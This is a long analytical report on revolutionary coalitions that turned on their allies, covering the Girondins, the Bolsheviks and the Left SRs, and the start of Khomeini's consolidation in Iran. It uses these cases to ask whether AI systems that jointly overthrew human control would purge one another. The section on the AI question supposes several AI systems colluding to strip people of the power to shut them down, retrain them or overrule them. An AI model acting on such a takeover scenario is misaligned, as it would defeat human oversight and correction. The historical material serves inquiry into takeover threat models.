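# Revolutionary coalitions that turned on their own partners, and whether AI systems would do the same

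## What it means for a revolutionary coalition to turn on its partners

A revolutionary coalition is a set of organisations that work together to overthrow a government. In several well-known revolutions, groups with little in common brought down a regime, and within a few years one of them had shut out, jailed, exiled or killed the others and ruled alone. The Bolsheviks did this in Russia after 1917, and the clerical followers of Ayatollah Khomeini did the same in Iran after 1979.

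The same question arises for artificial intelligence. If several AI systems with different goals overthrew human control together, would one of them then destroy or exclude the rest? Nobody has seen this happen, so the evidence must come from human history, mathematical models of alliances, and experiments. Using the historical evidence requires knowing who did what to whom, and writers on revolution are often imprecise about that.

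### Allies who agree only on the enemy

A faction is an organised group with its own leaders and aims inside a wider revolutionary coalition. Factions form a negative coalition when they agree on what they oppose but not on what should follow. The political scientist Robert Dix used the idea in a 1984 article on why revolutions succeed and fail. Mark Beissinger of Princeton later applied it to revolutions in large cities, including Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004. The groups he describes share little beyond a willingness to challenge the authorities, and they tend to gather around an abstract goal such as democracy. Such a goal suits them because each faction can support it while picturing a different government.

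Organisers accept such mixed allies largely because they need large numbers quickly. According to an LSE (2024) article on urban revolutions, an unarmed revolt in a capital has to bring hundreds of thousands of people together near the main government buildings within days or weeks. To grow that fast, it takes in everybody who wants the ruler gone. Its organisers are unlikely to spend that short time negotiating a constitution, so the breadth that helps the coalition win also leaves its largest disputes for afterwards. This explanation fits unarmed urban revolts best. A guerrilla movement that fights for years has time to be choosier about its allies, though it may still want many of them.

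Revolutionary allies often face a commitment problem in addition to their unsettled disputes, meaning that a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it would gain from breaking it. The disputes alone do not explain why one ally would jail another, since parties that disagree about nearly everything share power in many countries.

A revolutionary coalition might consist of two factions, one with a militia and the other with a large following among lawyers and civil servants. Before the regime falls, each needs the other, and the armed faction promises its partner half the seats in the new government. After the victory, the armed faction no longer needs help to win, no court or army can make it keep its promise, and it would gain by taking all the seats. The promise can therefore fail even if it was sincere and the factions agree on policy, since they can still want the same offices.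 The weaker faction can foresee this and may join anyway, because life under the old regime looks worse or because it expects to come out of the fight stronger than it does. This report later covers formal models of when such promises hold and when they break.

### How far a purge can go

A purge of partners is the removal of former allies from power by exclusion, ban, arrest, exile or killing. Scholars disagree about how harsh a removal must be to count as a purge. According to the political scientist Austin Matthews in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, some count only cases that end in jail or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. Matthews takes the broad view and divides a purge into two decisions. The dictator first decides how far to remove the target. Demotion leaves the person in a lower office, while expulsion removes them from every post. After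 an expulsion, the dictator decides the target's fate, which may be obscurity, exile, prison or execution.

Matthews has individual officials in mind. A scale for partners needs an extra step, because a government can do things to a faction that it cannot do to an official, such as outlaw its party and close its newspapers.

| Degree | What the winning faction does | What the losers still have |
|---|---|---|
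| Exclusion | Takes their seats, ministries and commands, and closes the way back to them | A legal organisation, members, a press |
| Ban | Outlaws the organisation and its publications | Members at liberty, who may work underground |
| Arrest | Jails leaders and active members | Their lives, and some prospect of release |
| Exile | Drives them out of the country | Their lives, and perhaps an organisation abroad |
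| Killing | Executes or murders them | Whatever the survivors can save |

The ranking of arrest and exile is debatable, since an exile can plot more easily than a prisoner. A faction may also suffer several of these fates at once, with some leaders dead, others abroad, and ordinary members having lost only their jobs.

The severity of the punishment affects people other than the victims. Matthews argues that executions may signal strength but may also alarm the surviving elites, who fear they will be next. Sparing a rival is less frightening, but some will take it for weakness. Matthews writes about dictators and their officials, but his reasoning seems to apply to a coalition of four or five factions too. How the first partner is removed helps the others decide whether to wait or to strike.

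### Internal purges and ordinary defeats

In an internal purge, the leaders of the winning faction remove some of its own members, as Stalin did with Trotsky. Both men were Bolsheviks, and the party had turned on its former partners years before.

Much of the modern research on purges concerns the removal of individuals from within a regime, or something close to it. Edward Goldring's book *Purges* (2026) is about such removals, according to New Books Network's summary, and one of its examples is Kim Jong Un's execution of his uncle. The uncle was a regime insider, not the leader of an allied movement, so a finding about cases like his may not hold for a party that a revolutionary government outlaws.

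The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, the people who helped them seize power. These people have bargaining power and useful ties to other elites. They look much like coalition partners, perhaps most of all when the dictator took power in a coup that changed the regime, the setting Goldring and Matthews (2023) study in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*. A workable test, taken from the definition of a faction, is whether they had an organisation of their own. A party leader whose militia fought alongside the dictator's was a partner, while a general who backed the coup and commanded only troops the dictator assigned to him was part of the winning side.

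An ally who loses an election, is outvoted in the assembly or is dropped from the cabinet has suffered an ordinary political defeat, provided the party can still organise and compete for the same offices next time. At first this can look exactly like exclusion, the mildest degree of purge, because ministers leave office in both cases. But if the winners have also dissolved the assembly, barred the party's candidates or taken over the body that counts the votes, they have purged their partner. Sometimes this only becomes clear at the next election, or when no election is held, so any count of purges will depend on how long after the defeat it is made.

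### The revolution that devours its children

People often sum up this subject with the saying that a revolution devours its children. The saying dates from 1793, four years into the French Revolution, and refers to Saturn, the god in classical myth who ate his children so that none could replace him.

*The Revolution Will Devour its Own, Like Saturn Devouring his Children* records a speech that Pierre Vergniaud gave on 13 March to the National Convention, the assembly then governing France. Vergniaud was a leading Girondin, one of a group of republicans who had started out as radicals and now faced more radical rivals. He complained that citizens were free only as long as they agreed with those who threatened to denounce them. He feared that "the revolution, like Saturn, will devour successively all its children" and leave only despotism behind. He died on the guillotine that October.

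Jacques Mallet du Pan, a royalist journalist from Geneva who had fled France in 1792, used the same image in an essay on the nature of the Revolution, also published in 1793. The essay circulated widely, and he often gets the credit. The Durango Herald editorial *You say you want a revolution*, for example, credits him with using it first, though Vergniaud appears to have the earlier claim.

Vergniaud and Mallet du Pan were both talking mainly about a purge of partners. Vergniaud was a partner under threat, while Mallet du Pan described the situation from outside, in a memorandum he sent to the kings of Prussia and Sardinia in April 1793. He wrote that the Jacobins had been close allies a year earlier, when they wanted to dethrone the king, and that they split as soon as they had done it. He expected one side to massacre or expel the other.

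Mallet du Pan described two factions, though he called them all Jacobins. The Girondins had held the ministries and run the committees since the king's fall, and they wanted a representative republic in which Paris had less influence. Their opponents, led by Robespierre, Marat and Danton, had the support of the city government, the neighbourhood assemblies and the commander of the Paris guard. Mallet du Pan was a hostile witness who thought the two sides equally wicked and was urging foreign kings to make war on both, but his forecast of a purge came true within months.

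Vergniaud's word "successively" implies that those who defeated the Girondins would be devoured in their turn. By the end of 1793 the Committee of Public Safety, the small body that had gathered power, feared people on its own side. The Center for History and New Media's *Revolution Devours Its Own* names the followers of Jacques-René Hébert, who wanted to speed the Revolution up, and the "Indulgents" around Danton, who wanted to moderate it. Danton had stood with Robespierre against the Girondins, so his execution the following spring was closer to an internal purge, as was Robespierre's own fall that summer.

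Later writers have applied the saying both to revolutions that kill their own leaders and to those that kill members of rival parties. The Durango Herald illustrates it with Robespierre and Trotsky, whose own colleagues removed them. An opinion article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, applies it to the Girondins and calls it "nearly always true", with the American Revolution as an exception. Neither article gives a count. Almost every revolution will fit the saying if killing a rival party and killing one of its own leaders ten years later both qualify, so the saying is a poor guide to how often coalitions turn on their partners.

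### The question about AI systems

An AI takeover is the overthrow of human control by one or more AI systems. It resembles a revolution by a coalition when several systems with different goals carry it out together. Suppose three systems, each from a different developer, cooperate to take away people's power to shut them down, retrain them or overrule them. If they succeed, they might divide the power they have won and keep to the division, or one of them, or two acting together, might remove the rest.

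If a single AI system took over alone, it would have no partners to purge. A thousand copies of one system, all pursuing the same goal, are more like one faction than a coalition, and if the system deleted some of them, the closest human comparison would be a purge within a faction. But the copies' goals could diverge, and at some point it would make more sense to treat them as separate factions.

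A human coup that uses AI is also a different case. In such a coup, a president, a general or the head of a company seizes power with the help of obedient AI systems, and a person still rules afterward. If that ruler then turns on the officers who helped, it is still a human purge, even if software carries it out.

The scale of severity carries over only partly to AI systems. The winners could exclude another system from decisions or cut it off from computing hardware. They could suspend it and keep its stored files, which resembles arrest because someone could later switch it back on. Deleting every copy would correspond to killing. It is less clear what exile would mean for software. In an ordinary defeat, the losing system would have a smaller share of resources or influence, under rules that gave it a real chance to regain what it lost.

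How much the human record bears on AI systems depends on three things. The first is how regularly revolutionary coalitions turn on their partners. A list of famous purges doesn't give a rate, because it leaves out the coalitions that quarrelled, held elections and dropped out of popular memory.

One possible cause of these purges is the loss of a common enemy. Mallet du Pan argued in a later pamphlet that fear held the French revolutionary parties together, and that they would have begun to divide once the threats at home ended if they had not gone to war abroad. His theory does not fit easily with the events of 1793, when the Girondins were guillotined even though France was at war with much of Europe. A second possible cause is the commitment problem, and a third is control of force, meaning command of the armed units, police and militias able to decide a fight between factions. These causes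 can operate together, but they lead to different expectations about when a coalition will hold.

The last question is whether the same causes would exist among AI systems. A general resemblance between the two situations does very little to answer it. If human factions turned on each other because nobody could enforce a promise, it matters whether AI systems could enforce theirs. If the deciding factor was that one faction controlled the troops, it matters how evenly the victorious AI systems would share control of whatever served the same purpose.

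## The Russian case, 1917 to 1922

Russia had two revolutions in 1917. In February, strikes and an army mutiny in Petrograd, then the capital, brought down the tsar, and nearly every opposition party welcomed his fall. In October one of those parties, the Bolsheviks, overthrew the government that had replaced him. By the end of 1922 the Bolsheviks had driven all the others out of public life, including the only party that had shared a cabinet with them.

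The main liberal party was the Constitutional Democrats, or Kadets. The Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs) were the party of the peasants, who made up most of the population. The Mensheviks and the Bolsheviks were two halves of a Marxist party that had split years before. Most Mensheviks thought Russia needed a long period of liberal democracy before it could have socialism, while the Bolshevik leader, Lenin, wanted a socialist revolution soon. Russia's calendar ran thirteen days behind the Western one until February 1918, and this section uses the Russian calendar for dates before then.

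### Dual power, February to September 1917

No coalition planned the February revolution. According to New Politics, the socialist groups in Petrograd had planned leaflets, speeches and perhaps a demonstration or two for International Women's Day. Women textile workers went on strike and called on the men in the bigger factories to join them, and by the next day 400,000 people had stopped work. Within about a week the garrison had mutinied and the tsar had abdicated, though the victorious parties had never discussed how to share power.

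Two bodies then claimed authority, an arrangement known as dual power. Liberal politicians from the old parliament formed most of the Provisional Government, which ran the ministries. Workers and soldiers elected the Petrograd Soviet, a council led at first by Mensheviks and SRs. The Soviet had more control over the troops than the government did. In its first order, it told soldiers to obey the government's military commands only when these did not conflict with its own.

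The Soviet's leaders could perhaps have taken power themselves. One later explanation for why they didn't is that they doubted their ability to govern, but Mike Haynes finds this too simple and thinks their politics held them back. In May several of them joined the liberals in the cabinet. The Bolsheviks kept their seats in the Soviet but stayed out of the government.

This coalition of liberals and moderate socialists lost support over the summer. It put off serious reforms until voters could elect a Constituent Assembly to settle Russia's future, and its offensive at the front failed. The Russian Reader's *Why the Bolsheviks Won* gives both as reasons for the coalition's decline.

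In July 1917 soldiers, sailors and workers rose up in Petrograd, but the uprising failed. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch (2010) found that the Bolsheviks' Military Organization had encouraged it against the wishes of the party's Central Committee. The government accused Lenin of being a German agent, and he went into hiding. Many other leading Bolsheviks went to jail. Irakli Tsereteli, a Menshevik minister who also led the moderate socialists in the Soviet, headed an effort to criminalise the party. Moderate socialists therefore helped to jail members of a rival revolutionary faction before the Bolsheviks could jail them.

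The two sides cooperated once more in late August, when General Lavr Kornilov moved against the capital and Bolsheviks in the soviets helped organise the forces that stopped him. The Bolsheviks' popularity recovered, and they won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet.

### October and the talks on an all-socialist government

The Bolsheviks took power through the Military Revolutionary Committee, which the Petrograd Soviet set up on 9 October to watch over the government's orders to the troops. The government wanted to send most of the garrison to the front, and the Bolshevik-dominated committee used this as grounds for taking command of most units in the city. On 24 October the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, tried to curb the left. The committee struck back, describing every step as defence of the Soviet, and left the government isolated in the Winter Palace. According to Rabinowitch,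 the open assault that Lenin had demanded for more than a month only became feasible at this point, and it was over by the following night.

The Bolsheviks seized power just before the Second Congress of Soviets, where a large majority of delegates were ready to vote for a government of all the socialist parties. Rabinowitch concludes that Lenin wanted the old government gone before the congress opened so that the delegates could not create a coalition in which moderate socialists had real influence. This is an inference about motive, but it explains why Lenin would not wait one more day for a vote that his side was going to win.

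The Mensheviks, the right-wing SRs and the Jewish Bund walked out of the congress in protest. According to Siegelbaum's *Destruction of the Left*, the Left SRs, a radical wing then breaking away from the SR party, stayed and took 29 of the 101 seats on the soviets' new Executive Committee. Victor Serge, a writer who joined the Bolsheviks in 1919, gives them only 20. He also says that the Bolsheviks had no wish to govern alone and offered the Left SRs places in the cabinet, but that they refused because they wanted a government that included every party in the soviets. The new cabinet, the Council of People's Commissars or Sovnarkom, was therefore entirely Bolshevik. The moderates had given up their own seats, but in response to a seizure of power that Lenin had probably timed to keep them from sharing it.

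A broader government remained possible for about a week. On 26 October the national railway union threatened to stop the trains unless the parties formed a government of all socialists, from the Bolsheviks to the small, moderate Popular Socialists. Cinnella (1997), in *The tragedy of the Russian Revolution*, follows the historian Oliver Radkey in blaming hard-liners on both sides for the talks' failure. In his view the Bolshevik minority and the left and centre of the SR party might have reached an agreement. But on 29 October Abram Gots, the SRs' chief organiser, launched a rising of officer cadets in Petrograd. Most of the Bolshevik Central Committee also rejected a broad coalition, and five members, including Kamenev and Zinoviev, resigned over this.

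*In the Workshop of the Revolution* (1953), a memoir by the Left SR leader Steinberg, dates the Central Committee's resolution to 2 November. By then the Bolsheviks had less need to bargain. They had beaten Kerensky's attempt to retake Petrograd and were winning a week of street fighting in Moscow. Some of them had taken the talks seriously while the outcome of the fighting was in doubt, and the railway union had no other way to make the party share power once the party was safe.

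### The partnership with the Left SRs

Lenin still needed an ally in the countryside. Early in 1918 the Bolsheviks had 207 organisations in farming areas, with 4,122 peasant members, covering only 3 to 4 percent of rural districts. Their Land Decree had taken over the SRs' programme of giving the land to those who worked it, but they had few people in the villages who could carry it out. The Left SRs had such people and also brought the support of a peasant congress, which made the government look like more than the rule of one city party. Cinnella thinks the Bolsheviks would soon have fallen without the Left SRs.

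The Left SRs bargained before they joined the government, Sovnarkom. Under rules adopted on 17 November, Sovnarkom answered to the soviets' Executive Committee, which had to approve all laws and important orders. Every commissar was to report to the committee weekly. Sovnarkom could act first and report later only when fighting enemies of the revolution. The Left SRs also had the committee enlarged to include peasant delegates. By 12 December they held the commissariats of agriculture, justice, and posts and telegraphs, according to Siegelbaum. The Insider gives a total of eight commissariats.

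These rules were a written attempt to solve the commitment problem, but they left the Bolsheviks free to act first in an emergency, and emergencies were frequent over the next few years. The committee lost more disputes with Sovnarkom than it won, though its peasant section, under the Left SR leader Maria Spiridonova, kept real independence and shaped the land redistribution of 1918. At the Left SR congress that April, Steinberg, the former commissar of justice, told the delegates that he had never held real power.

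The two parties disagreed over repression from the start. In early November the Left SRs opposed a decree closing the "bourgeois" newspapers. At the end of the month Sovnarkom ordered the arrest of the Kadet leaders as enemies of the people, and Steinberg protested that this looked like preparation to disrupt the Constituent Assembly. Trotsky, who had led the Petrograd Soviet in October, replied that within a month the terror would take more frightful forms and that "not the fortress but the guillotine will await our enemies."

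Russians had voted for the Constituent Assembly in November. The SRs took about 40 percent of the vote, the Bolsheviks about 24 percent, the Kadets about 5 percent and the Mensheviks about 3 percent. Much of the rest went to parties of national minorities. The Bolsheviks did far better in Petrograd and Moscow, where they came close to half, and among soldiers stationed near those cities. The SR total does not separate the Left SRs from the rest of the party, because in most places voters chose from lists drawn up before the Left SRs split off, so nobody knows how many peasants would have preferred them.

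The Assembly met on 5 January 1918 and refused to put itself under the authority of the soviets. Guards closed the session early the next morning, and the government dissolved the Assembly that day. The Left SRs agreed to the dissolution. They had earlier defended the Assembly's right to meet, and in December one of their leaders, Prosh Proshian, told the Executive Committee that they had been sincere, but that the Assembly was now claiming full power, which put it in conflict with the soviets. The Bolsheviks had removed the SRs from national power with the help of a party that had been part of the SRs a few months earlier.

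The Left SRs also took part in repression. In December the government created the Cheka, a political police force, and the Left SR Vyacheslav Aleksandrovich became its deputy head and could issue orders in its director's name. Kamkov, another Left SR leader, had said in November that only weak political organisations needed terror, but in April Proshian told the party's congress that the people's power often had to use arrests and political terror. Over the winter, the two parties' newspapers had commented on events in much the same tone.

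### How the alliance ended

In March 1918 the Bolsheviks signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, ceding a huge amount of territory to make peace with Germany. The Left SRs expected revolution in Germany and regarded the treaty as surrender to imperialism, so they resigned from the cabinet, Sovnarkom. They kept their places in the soviets and the Cheka. Many members disliked the decision to resign. Spiridonova called it a grievous crime to abandon the agriculture commissariat during the land reform, and a delegate from Smolensk reported that people there sided with the Bolsheviks on the peace. The party congress approved the withdrawal but left open a return to government.

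While the Left SRs were still partly in the coalition, the Bolsheviks turned on other groups. In April the Cheka raided houses that anarchist groups held in Moscow and broke up their armed units. Many anarchists had supported the October seizure, though they had never joined the government. During the spring the Mensheviks and right-wing SRs won several provincial soviet elections, but higher soviet bodies annulled the results. On 14 June the Executive Committee expelled both parties and told local soviets to do the same. The two parties had walked out of a congress in October but had remained free to return and compete for seats. The expulsion ended that freedom at a time when they were winning elections.

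The Left SRs were also gaining, mainly because the Bolsheviks had begun sending armed squads to take grain from the villages. A June 1918 decree set up committees of the village poor to help take the grain. Many local soviets resisted, often under Left SR leadership, and in some places the Bolsheviks dissolved the soviet and had a new one elected. The Bolsheviks were therefore attacking their partner's base in the countryside before the final break. At the same time, Cinnella's evidence from the congress minutes shows that local branches of the two parties were still working together in many provinces, and that some Bolsheviks conceded equal representation to the Left SRs even where the Bolsheviks had a majority.

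On 24 June the Left SRs' central committee decided that assassinating leading representatives of Germany would be possible and useful. The party hoped to provoke Germany into ending the peace. Its leaders expected German troops to invade and perhaps take Moscow, and they thought the peasants would then rise against the invaders, as peasants had in Ukraine. Several delegates at the party's congress a few days later warned that the workers and peasants in their districts would not fight.

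The Fifth Congress of Soviets opened in Moscow on 4 July. Of its 1,164 voting delegates, 773 were Bolsheviks and 353 were Left SRs. The Left SRs suspected fraud in the count, and Cinnella notes that at least one historian also has serious doubts about it. The Bolshevik majority left them no chance of overturning the treaty by vote. On 6 July two Left SRs, one of whom worked for the Cheka, killed the German ambassador, Count Mirbach.

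Fighting between the two parties followed the assassination. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Assassination of the German Ambassador* (1918) reprints statements by both. The Left SRs called on workers and Red Army men to defend the revolution, and accused the Bolsheviks of taking orders from German hangmen. The Bolsheviks described an attempt to seize the state. A Cheka detachment under the Left SR Dmitry Popov had arrested Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the Cheka, and other officials, fired on Red Army units, and held the telegraph office for about two hours. Latvian riflemen loyal to the government put the rising down within a day.

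Cinnella thinks the Left SRs meant to force the Bolsheviks into war with Germany and hoped to remain their allies afterwards. The minutes of the Left SRs' October congress support this view, since a party leader admitted there that nobody had expected the Bolsheviks to defend the German side so firmly. The minutes are also evidence against a theory that the Bolsheviks had arranged the killing to get rid of a rival, because the Left SR leadership took responsibility for the decision. Still, the Left SRs had arrested the chief of the political police and taken over the telegraph, so they could hardly expect the Bolsheviks to treat the affair as a protest. They had tried to overturn the government's main foreign policy by violence, and almost any government would have used force against them.

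The punishment reached well beyond the people who had taken part. The Bolsheviks shot Aleksandrovich and a group of Popov's men, jailed Spiridonova and other leaders, and that month expelled the Left SRs from soviets all over Russia. They dismissed Left SR deputies who were in a minority, but if the Left SRs had a majority, they dissolved the soviet by force and installed a more reliable one. Some deputies kept their seats by condemning the rising, occasionally in writing. A delegate reported that the Left SRs remaining on the provincial soviet in Vladimir had heard that the Communists, as the Bolsheviks now called themselves, would tolerate them for the time being and get rid of them later.

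By autumn the Left SR party had almost fallen apart. Two groups of members rejected the uprising and founded their own parties, one of which merged into the Bolshevik party in November 1918. Many other members joined the Bolsheviks individually. Cinnella judges that the Bolsheviks treated the Left SR leaders more leniently than other opponents, partly because Lenin remembered how useful they had been.

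### The last rivals, 1918 to 1922

Despite the expulsion order, the Mensheviks and SRs went on taking part in some soviets, had a loyal following in the trade unions, and sent delegates to national soviet congresses as late as 1920. Their position depended on the course of the civil war against the anti-Bolshevik White armies and on how useful or dangerous the two parties seemed at the time. Early in 1921, with the war largely won, the government rounded up their leaders and imprisoned or exiled them. According to Siegelbaum, it did so without a formal decree.

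In March 1921 sailors rebelled at Kronstadt, a naval base outside Petrograd that had been one of the Bolsheviks' strongholds in 1917. They demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot, free speech for the socialist parties and anarchists, and the release of socialist prisoners. The Bolsheviks had once promised this kind of soviet democracy. The Red Army stormed the base across the ice. During the fighting, the Bolshevik party congress banned organised factions within the party. It was years before party leaders used the ban against major opponents, and Stalin removed his Politburo allies later in the decade.

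In the summer of 1922 the government put leaders of the SR party on public trial for armed struggle and terrorism. The court sentenced twelve defendants to death, including Gots. The government suspended the executions on the condition that the party give up armed resistance. By then SRs and Mensheviks had no legal organisation through which they could win office.

### Whether the victims had been partners

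The Bolsheviks had never governed with the liberals and had little in common with them beyond wanting the tsar gone in February. The Provisional Government they overthrew in October was a rival that had jailed their leaders in July and that they had openly opposed since the spring. Its overthrow was more the second stage of a struggle between the winners of February than a betrayal of partners.

The moderate socialists are a harder case. They had fought the tsar for many years, sat with the Bolsheviks in the soviets, and joined them against Kornilov, but their ministers had treated the Bolsheviks as criminals. Many Bolshevik supporters still expected a joint government. Rabinowitch, quoted in Historical Materialism, writes that Petrograd's workers and soldiers took "All Power to the Soviets" to mean a government of every party in the Soviet. By that standard, the Bolsheviks excluded people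 with whom they had promised to share power, even though the leaders on both sides no longer trusted each other.

The Left SRs best fit the definition of a purged partner. They had their own organisation and aims, they held cabinet posts under agreed terms, and the Bolsheviks removed them by arrest and expulsion. However, they had left the cabinet by choice and taken up arms first. In Russia, one faction removed many others, but the removals differ too much to count as one kind of event.

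### Why the Bolsheviks won

Lenin's party was less disciplined in autumn 1917 than popular accounts of its success often suggest. In September Lenin, writing from hiding, demanded an immediate rising, and the Central Committee ignored him. Rabinowitch believes that obeying him would have led to a worse defeat than the one in July. On 10 October ten of twelve committee members voted to prepare an insurrection, but they did little about it for two weeks, partly because their own organisers reported that workers and soldiers would not rise before the soviet congress met. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* also describes the early Bolshevik party as weak and torn by internal conflict.

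Party discipline explains more of what happened in 1918. After July the Left SRs argued among themselves over why they had killed Mirbach and whether to join the committees of the village poor. At their October congress 12 delegates rejected the committees altogether, 30 would join on conditions and 24 saw no obstacle to joining. The Bolsheviks quarrelled too, but they had more experienced leaders and united against outsiders. The Left SR party was less than a year old and had few educated organisers, so the Bolsheviks could beat it without being perfectly united themselves.

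Armed support mattered at almost every step. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had most of the Petrograd garrison. In Moscow the SRs called on the people to resist, but the response was weak because their soldiers and workers had left them. In January 1918 armed guards closed the Constituent Assembly, whose largest party had millions of votes but few troops at hand. When the Left SRs rose in July, they had a Cheka detachment with cannon and armoured cars, but the government had steadier units and the rising collapsed. The Bolsheviks repeatedly won with quite small forces because those forces were in the right city. Votes in distant villages could not save the Assembly, but they did mean that the Bolsheviks had to find a rural ally afterwards.

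The Bolsheviks also benefited from their rivals' mistakes. George Mason University's *Lenin and the First Communist Revolutions, IV* cites the Harvard historian Richard Pipes on how Kerensky stopped the military staff from arresting or disarming Bolsheviks after July. The moderates then left the soviet congress on the night they might have organised a majority against one-party rule. Each group that the Bolsheviks removed had recently quarrelled with the next group to be removed. In 1918 the Mensheviks and SRs disagreed over whether to fight the Bolsheviks or work inside the soviets, and the Left SRs refused to join either party against the Bolsheviks.

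Promises of peace and land won the Bolsheviks much of their following in 1917, and the land reform they carried out with the Left SRs gave them roots in the villages. Few people foresaw that the peace would also weaken the Left SRs. Peasants who hated the grain squads still did not want another war with Germany, so in opposing the peace the Left SRs had chosen the issue on which their own supporters were least likely to follow them. Popularity is a weaker explanation for the Bolsheviks' success in the summer of 1918, when they were losing local elections and much of their support in the cities, and were annulling results they did not like.

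The civil war cannot have caused the earliest removals. The ban on newspapers, the order to arrest the Kadets and the closing of the Assembly all came before the large-scale fighting that began in mid-1918, although there had been armed clashes since October 1917. The war may explain why repression became so severe and so hard to reverse, and there is a general theory that such wars harden revolutionary regimes. The war also delayed the final suppression of the Mensheviks and SRs, which the government carried out when the fighting was nearly over, at a time of strikes and peasant revolts.

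### Plan or emergency

Historians disagree most about whether the Bolsheviks intended all this. Pipes believed they did. According to his publisher, Penguin Random House, *The Russian Revolution* argues that October was a coup by a small minority and that terror was part of the revolution from the outset. His *A Concise History of the Russian Revolution*, according to Publishers Weekly, argues that a tightly organised conspiracy seized power with almost no mass involvement, and that Lenin's police state prepared the way for Stalin. Service notes that Pipes had worked on Soviet affairs in Ronald Reagan's White House. Pipes's critics have often connected his politics with his history.

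Rabinowitch grew up with a view close to Pipes's. His father had fled Russia in 1918, and the émigrés his family hosted agreed that October was a coup by fanatics. He changed his mind after reading party minutes and newspapers from 1917, and later the archives that opened under Gorbachev. He now describes October as a real expression of popular anger, carried out by a party that was open and divided. He finds no plan for dictatorship and argues that the party and the soviets became authoritarian in stages during 1918, as leaders dealt with one emergency after another and thought mainly of survival.

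The two historians are partly answering different questions. Pipes is right that a small number of people carried out the October seizure and that most Russians voted for other parties. But the Bolsheviks won a quarter of the national vote and nearly half the vote in the two largest cities, so they were much more than a conspiracy. Rabinowitch's evidence that the party was open is strong for Petrograd in 1917, but an open party can still have a leader who is determined not to share power. His explanation of why Lenin struck before the congress met is some of the best evidence that Lenin was such a leader.

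*The Bolsheviks in Power*, an Anarchist Library review of Rabinowitch's later book, makes the related criticism that the Bolsheviks always aimed at power for their party, even though at first they pictured a government that an elected soviet congress would choose and control. They could have had this aim without planning to jail other socialists, since a party can intend to rule alone, expect to keep winning elections, and turn to force when it starts to lose them.

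The order of events suggests that different removals had different causes. Lenin and most of the Central Committee deliberately excluded the moderate socialists while a coalition was still on offer, against the wishes of several senior colleagues. Over the next three years the Bolsheviks expelled the moderates, tolerated them in some places, and finally arrested them, which looks much less planned. Lenin made a real bargain with the Left SRs because he needed support in the villages, and both sides kept parts of it for months.

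It is uncertain whether that bargain could have lasted. The Bolsheviks had already expelled the other socialists and were replacing hostile village soviets, so the Left SRs had reason to fear they would be next. The two parties were also fighting over grain, and a Left SR majority at a later soviet congress would have tested the Bolsheviks' hold on power. But the Left SRs were growing quickly, and in June one of their provincial delegates thought patient work could win them the countryside within two or three months. Their leaders lost that advantage by trying to restart a war, which gave the Bolsheviks both a reason and an excuse to destroy the party.

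## The Iranian case, 1979 to 1983

Mohammad Reza Shah left Iran in January 1979 after months of mass protest, and his last government fell on 11 February. The coalition that brought him down ranged from senior clergy to Marxist guerrillas and was led by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric in his seventies who had been abroad for more than a decade. By May 1983 Khomeini's followers had pushed almost every other member of the coalition out of power and killed thousands of people. They usually dealt with one partner at a time, often while another partner approved. They had campaigned or governed beside nearly everyone they later removed, whereas the Bolsheviks had shared a cabinet with a single party for a few months.

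### The front against the Shah

The oldest grievance in the coalition dated from 1953, when the CIA and British intelligence helped to overthrow Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister who was trying to nationalise Iran's oil. Many nationalists never forgave the Tudeh, a communist party close to Moscow, for failing to support him then. Mossadegh's supporters had formed the National Front, and religious-minded liberals among them later founded the Freedom Movement under Mehdi Bazargan.

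| Faction | What it wanted | What it had in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Khomeini's clerical followers and their bazaar allies | An Islamic state, which for Khomeini meant rule by a senior jurist | Mosques, merchants, local committees, and a new party with an estimated 2.5 million members |
| Freedom Movement | A moderate Islamic republic | Experienced politicians, no militia |
| National Front | Constitutional government and free elections | A famous name, a small following, no militia |
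| Tudeh | Socialism in the long run, and a break with the United States now | Veteran organisers, few members inside Iran, some sympathetic officers |
| Fedaian | A Marxist revolution | Guerrillas, perhaps 5,000 across its later factions |
| Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK) | A revolution inspired by both Islam and Marxism | Guerrillas and a fast-growing student following |
| Kurdish parties | Self-rule for the Kurdish region | Their own fighters |
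| Followers of Grand Ayatollah Shariatmadari | The old constitution, several parties, clergy out of government | A party claiming 3 million members, strongest in Azerbaijan |

The membership figures for the two mass parties are loose estimates or the parties' own claims. The evidence on the guerrillas is better, at least for their losses. In *Tortured Confessions* (1999), the historian Ervand Abrahamian counted 368 guerrillas who died between 1971 and 1977, including 172 from the Fedaian and 83 from the MEK. He thinks they threatened the Shah more through their appeal to young people than through their attacks. In February 1979, however, the guerrillas supplied much of the armed force that finished off the old regime. The clergy could bring out large crowds, but some of their partners had more experience with guns at that point.

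Many of the coalition's leaders knew one another from the Shah's prisons, where they had not always got on. In 1975 a conservative cleric circulated a ruling among prisoners that Muslims who had turned to Marxism were ritually unclean, so a believer who touched them would spoil his prayers. Religious inmates then demanded separate showers, clothes lines and dishes. The MEK rejected the ruling because it would divide the opposition. Bazargan went along with it, although one leftist remembered Bazargan giving him fruit and making him promise to keep it secret. According to Abrahamian, a prominent cleric told another leftist that if the clergy came to power they would "have no choice but to eliminate all you leftists." At least some on the left had therefore heard the threat, though one man's remark doesn't prove that the clergy had a plan.

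Khomeini's theory of government, *velayat-e faqih*, gave supreme authority to a senior religious jurist. He kept it out of his public statements while the coalition was forming, and told people that the clergy did not want to rule. Many secular allies expected him to act as a spiritual guide and leave government to politicians. But Shariatmadari, whom many Azerbaijanis considered Khomeini's superior in scholarship, criticised the theory openly during the revolution. The allies who were later shocked by it therefore had some warning, though few could have known how much of it Khomeini would insist on.

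### A state beside the government

Khomeini appointed Bazargan prime minister on 4 February 1979. The appointment reassured the middle class and gave the revolution people who knew how to run ministries. But Bazargan did not control the bodies that made many of the decisions or the people who carried them out.

Khomeini had formed the Revolutionary Council in January, before returning from exile. Over the following months it passed hundreds of laws, on matters ranging from nationalising banks to nurses' pay. Its membership stayed secret until early 1980. Bazargan and some other politicians sat on the council at one time or another, but that gave his cabinet no authority over it.

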